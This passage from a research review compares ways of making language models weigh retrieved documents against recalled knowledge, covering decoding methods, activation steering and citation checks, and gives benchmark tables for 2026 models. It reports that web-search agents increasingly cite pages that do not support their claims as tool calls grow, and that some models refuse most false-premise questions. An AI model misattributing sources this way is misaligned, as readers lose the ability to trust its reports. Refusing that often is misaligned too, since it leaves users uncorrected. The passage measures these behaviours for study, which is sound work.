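| SQuAD, ordinary prompt | 16.4 | 7.1 | 23.5 |
| SQuAD, prompt stressing the document | 9.0 | 14.1 | 23.1 |
| SQuAD, decoding method | 9.0 | 16.4 | 25.4 |

Both remedies made the models rely less on recall but misread the document more often. The decoding method increased the total on both sets.

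Zhang and colleagues' method has the model write down what it knows about the question, use those facts to find the relevant parts of the document, and reason from there. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 67.8% to 79.9% on MuSiQue and from 69.5% to 86.3% on SQuAD. The correct answers in both tests come from the document, so the gains show that the model read the document better but not that it could recognise a bad one.

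### The same question with right and wrong facts

Pham Van and Tran tested judgement more directly by keeping each question fixed and changing only the supplied facts. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point and an abstention scored 0. Totals were scaled from −100 to 100. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the facts or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 with right facts and −57 to −74 with wrong ones. GenRead, which answers from the model's own knowledge, scored close to zero in both cases.

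AdaCAD showed the same trade-off on Llama-3.1-8B. When the document's facts were right, it scored 66.8, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary prompt. Pham Van and Tran also looked at 267 cases where the document was wrong but the model knew the answer. The model answered 69.7% of them wrongly with AdaCAD, 47.9% with context-aware decoding and 19.9% with the ordinary prompt. It answered only 11% to 13% correctly with each method, so amplifying the document mostly turned abstentions into errors. As reported earlier, the size of the disagreement, which AdaCAD uses as its weight, does not show whether the document or the model's recall is right.

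Their own system adds the notes described earlier, in which the model states what it knows. A small classifier then estimates how likely each candidate answer is to be right. The developer supplies π, the share of documents expected to be right, and the system adjusts every answer that comes from a document:

log-odds(new) = log-odds(old) + log-odds(π) − log-odds(π₀)

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). π₀ is the share of documents in the classifier's training data that were right, which was 25%. Suppose the classifier gives a document's answer a 50% chance of being right. If the developer expects 75% of documents to be right, the formula raises that chance to 90%. The system abstains if no answer has more than a 50% chance of being right.

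The system scored 45.3 on Qwen and 35.0 on Llama when π was set to 25%, its true value in the main test. The best alternatives scored 29.4 and 27.5. Removing the notes lowered the system's scores by 21.7 and 14.4 points, more than removing the classifier did, so evidence about the model's knowledge mattered most. The system's advantage disappeared when nearly all the documents were right, because following them was then the best policy.

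The system also fails when the model knows little about the subject. On questions about housing law, Qwen's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, and the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt. On another outside test, the classifier estimated that answers had a 49% chance of being right on average, but only 18% were right. A developer also may not know how often the documents are right.

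### Setting trust by instruction

Intent-guided decoding gets its trust setting from the user's instruction. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested it with two prompts. One told the model to answer strictly from the document, and the other told it to treat the document as possibly misleading and give the true answer. The method combines predictions from the user's prompt, a prompt to follow the document, and three prompts without the document:

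new probability ∝ p_user × (p_doc / p_recall)^λ

A positive λ favours the document and a negative one favours recall. When the two agree, λ is close to zero. Otherwise, λ depends on which prediction is more confident and on a trust setting, which Jin and colleagues fixed by hand at 0.9 for the "follow the document" prompt and 0.3 for the "true answer" prompt. If the model strongly prefers the recalled answer without the document, and the user's prompt does not favour the document's answer, the method skips this step and gives the recalled answer.

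The table compares ordinary decoding with intent-guided decoding. Each figure is an average over three question sets, in percent.

| Model | False document, told to follow it: gave its answer | False document, told to give the true answer: did so | Accurate document, told to give the true answer: did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.7 → 86.4 | 17.3 → 65.7 | 84.7 → 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82.5 → 90.1 | 30.0 → 73.9 | 86.2 → 81.4 |
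| Llama-3-8B | 78.4 → 82.3 | 35.6 → 58.8 | 83.7 → 79.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.4 → 81.3 | 13.4 → 42.6 | 71.9 → 69.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.3 → 84.4 | 32.5 → 56.9 | 81.3 → 77.3 |

Telling models to give the true answer did little by itself. Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of one question set correctly without a document, but only 42.0% when given a false document and this instruction. Intent-guided decoding raised that to 77.0%. By the break-even calculation used earlier for prompts, the method would produce more true answers overall if more than about 5% to 15% of documents were false, depending on the model.

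Part of the gain came from comparing confidence rather than from the hand-set trust. Without that setting, Qwen2.5-14B still gave the true answer to 63.1% of the questions with false documents, about twice the rate for ordinary decoding. But the test may have been easier than real use, because the models often knew the answers to the questions with false documents, while two of the three sets with accurate documents covered facts they mostly didn't know. None of the sets isolated cases in which a model confidently remembers something out of date and the document is right, though correcting such memories is a major reason to use documents.

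### Changing the network

*ParamMute* weakens recall directly. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, a part that researchers think stores much of what the model knows. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, found that these networks were more active in layers 20 to 29 of Llama-3-8B when the model's answers contradicted an accurate document. They multiplied the output of selected networks by a number λ:

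new output = λ × normal output

In the main test, the networks in eight layers were switched off by setting λ to 0, and a small add-on was then trained to prefer documents. On questions where the model's recall was wrong, the share of answers that matched the accurate document rose from 63.4% to 69.5%, and the share that repeated the recalled error fell from 10.9% to 6.2%. Training alone gave 69.5% and 7.0%, so switching off the networks added little.

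This makes the model follow the document more often without improving its judgement. All the tests rewarded following the document, including one set in which the documents were false. The finished model was also far less able to answer correctly without a document, so it would suit a "use only the document" rule but not one that lets it fall back on recall.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, describe a change that works in either direction. They averaged a model's activations on questions alone and subtracted the average on the same questions with a false passage. They then added a multiple of this difference, *v*, to the activations *h* at one layer, on the last token of the prompt:

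*h*(new) = *h* + α*v*

A positive α favours recall and a negative one favours the passage. The table gives the results on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered passages.

| Model | Recalled answer: unchanged → steered to recall | Passage's answer: unchanged → steered to passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
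| Mistral-7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

The direction also worked on other tasks, though unevenly. On Llama-3.1-8B, a direction calculated from NQ-Swap raised the share of recalled answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on one set of conflicts but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on another. Steering towards the prompt raised scores by 5 to 20 points on RGB, a test with deliberately false retrieved evidence, and by 1 to 4 points on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit rules.

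When there was no conflicting passage, steering towards recall also spoiled 2% to 19% of the answers that the model had got right, and steering towards the passage spoiled 8% to 15%. The developer still has to choose the direction, as with the cache edits by Afendulev and colleagues. Fine-tuning can do more, as it did for Gemma-2-9B in MemToC, but there it mostly made Mistral-7B rely less on tools. None of these results shows that a model will become better at telling the reader about a conflict.

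### Checks outside the model

Software can check an answer without access to the model's internals. The simplest approach is to have the software copy quotations from the documents so that the model can't alter them. Simon Willison describes this pattern, which Matt Yeung named "deterministic quoting". Anthropic's citation feature, described earlier, works the same way.

If the model writes the quotation itself, a program can search for it in the source. In *GRACE* (2026), which builds questions from Canadian law, the model often joined the opening of a legal provision to the relevant subparagraph and left out the text between them. An exact search would have classed these valid quotations as invented, so the software also accepts quotations whose separate pieces all appear in the act, and it allows differences in spacing or formatting.

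Accepting separate pieces creates another risk. If an act says that a landlord "may not enter without notice", a quotation that joined "may" to "enter without notice" would pass a search for the pieces but reverse the meaning. A second check therefore has to compare the claim with the full passage. A prompt in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) does this for legal citations by asking a model to confirm that any quoted words appear on the cited page and that the page supports the specific claim, rather than just covering the same area of law.

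*AtomCite* (2026) distinguishes unsupported claims from claims that cite the wrong page. It checks each claim against only the cited page, and if that page doesn't support the claim, it searches nearby pages for a possible correction. This helps a reader find the evidence, but if the model recalled the fact and guessed the page number, the corrected citation is post-rationalised. *VeriCite* (2025) uses an entailment model to check a first draft, select evidence and revise the answer. It reports much better citations than the best alternatives, with answers about as accurate. However, in tests by Abbas and colleagues, entailment models did no better than chance at separating recalled claims from sourced ones.

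| Failure | Check that the source exists | Search for the quotation | Compare the claim with the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented document | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Invented quotation from a real document | Missed | Caught | Often caught |
| Real quotation that doesn't support the claim | Missed | Missed | Often caught |
| Recalled claim with a supporting citation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
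| Contradicting source left out | Missed | Missed | Missed |

To catch the last failure, the software would have to compare the answer with all the retrieved pages, not just the cited ones.

### Citation accuracy in 2026 models

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 14 models, which searched the web and wrote cited reports for 130 research queries. The study checked whether each link worked, then used a language model to judge whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table gives the percentage of citations that passed each check for some of the models.

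| Model | Link works | On topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |

Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The pages stayed on topic, so the agents were misreporting relevant sources more often.

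The scores may be somewhat too low because the software counted uncertain cases as failures. It also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may have been for only some of them.

These figures measure whether the cited sources support the claims, so they don't show how many claims came from recall. The same limit applies to Anthropic's own testing, in which Anthropic reports that its citation feature found more of the right passages and fewer wrong ones than prompting did.

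Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested five models on an invented world of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures. No model could have learned these facts in training, so the answers had to come from the document. With documents of up to about 64,000 tokens, the models found 98% to 100% of the facts. When asked for facts the document did not contain, they never made one up in 5,760 attempts.

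That is encouraging, but the models could not have answered from recall. Chandradevan and colleagues found that, with real facts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 usually answered from recall after a failed search. Models also refused often on Eliav's longer documents. When a question contained a false statement, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to answer 90% of the time at 128,000 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 79% of the time at 512,000. A model that refuses this often will rarely invent anything, but it also won't correct the user.

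### Many rules at once

Rules about sources often share a system prompt with dozens of other rules. Eliav also asked the five models to write short essays while following 10 to 160 rules, such as a word limit, an exact closing sentence, and lists of words to include or avoid. The table shows the percentage of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
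| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Some decline is inevitable as rules are added, because one broken rule fails the whole essay. If a model followed each rule 99.36% of the time and its errors were independent, it would follow all 10 rules in 93.8% of essays, as Sonnet 5 did, and all 40 in 77% (0.9936⁴⁰). Sonnet 5 followed all 40 in only 24%, so each additional rule seems to have made the others harder to follow. The task also becomes harder, since it is difficult to fit dozens of required words into a short essay.

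*Instruction Capacity* (2026) avoids that problem by testing separate rules for replacing words in meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, could apply about 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only about 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. The number of rules a model can handle therefore depends on how often it has to apply them, and a rule to label every claim applies throughout a report.

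Moving the rules can improve compliance, but the best place for them differs between models. In a test with 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with individual rules by 6.6 percentage points, lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7 and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5's. Neither study included rules about sources, so a developer has to test such rules within the full prompt the model will receive.
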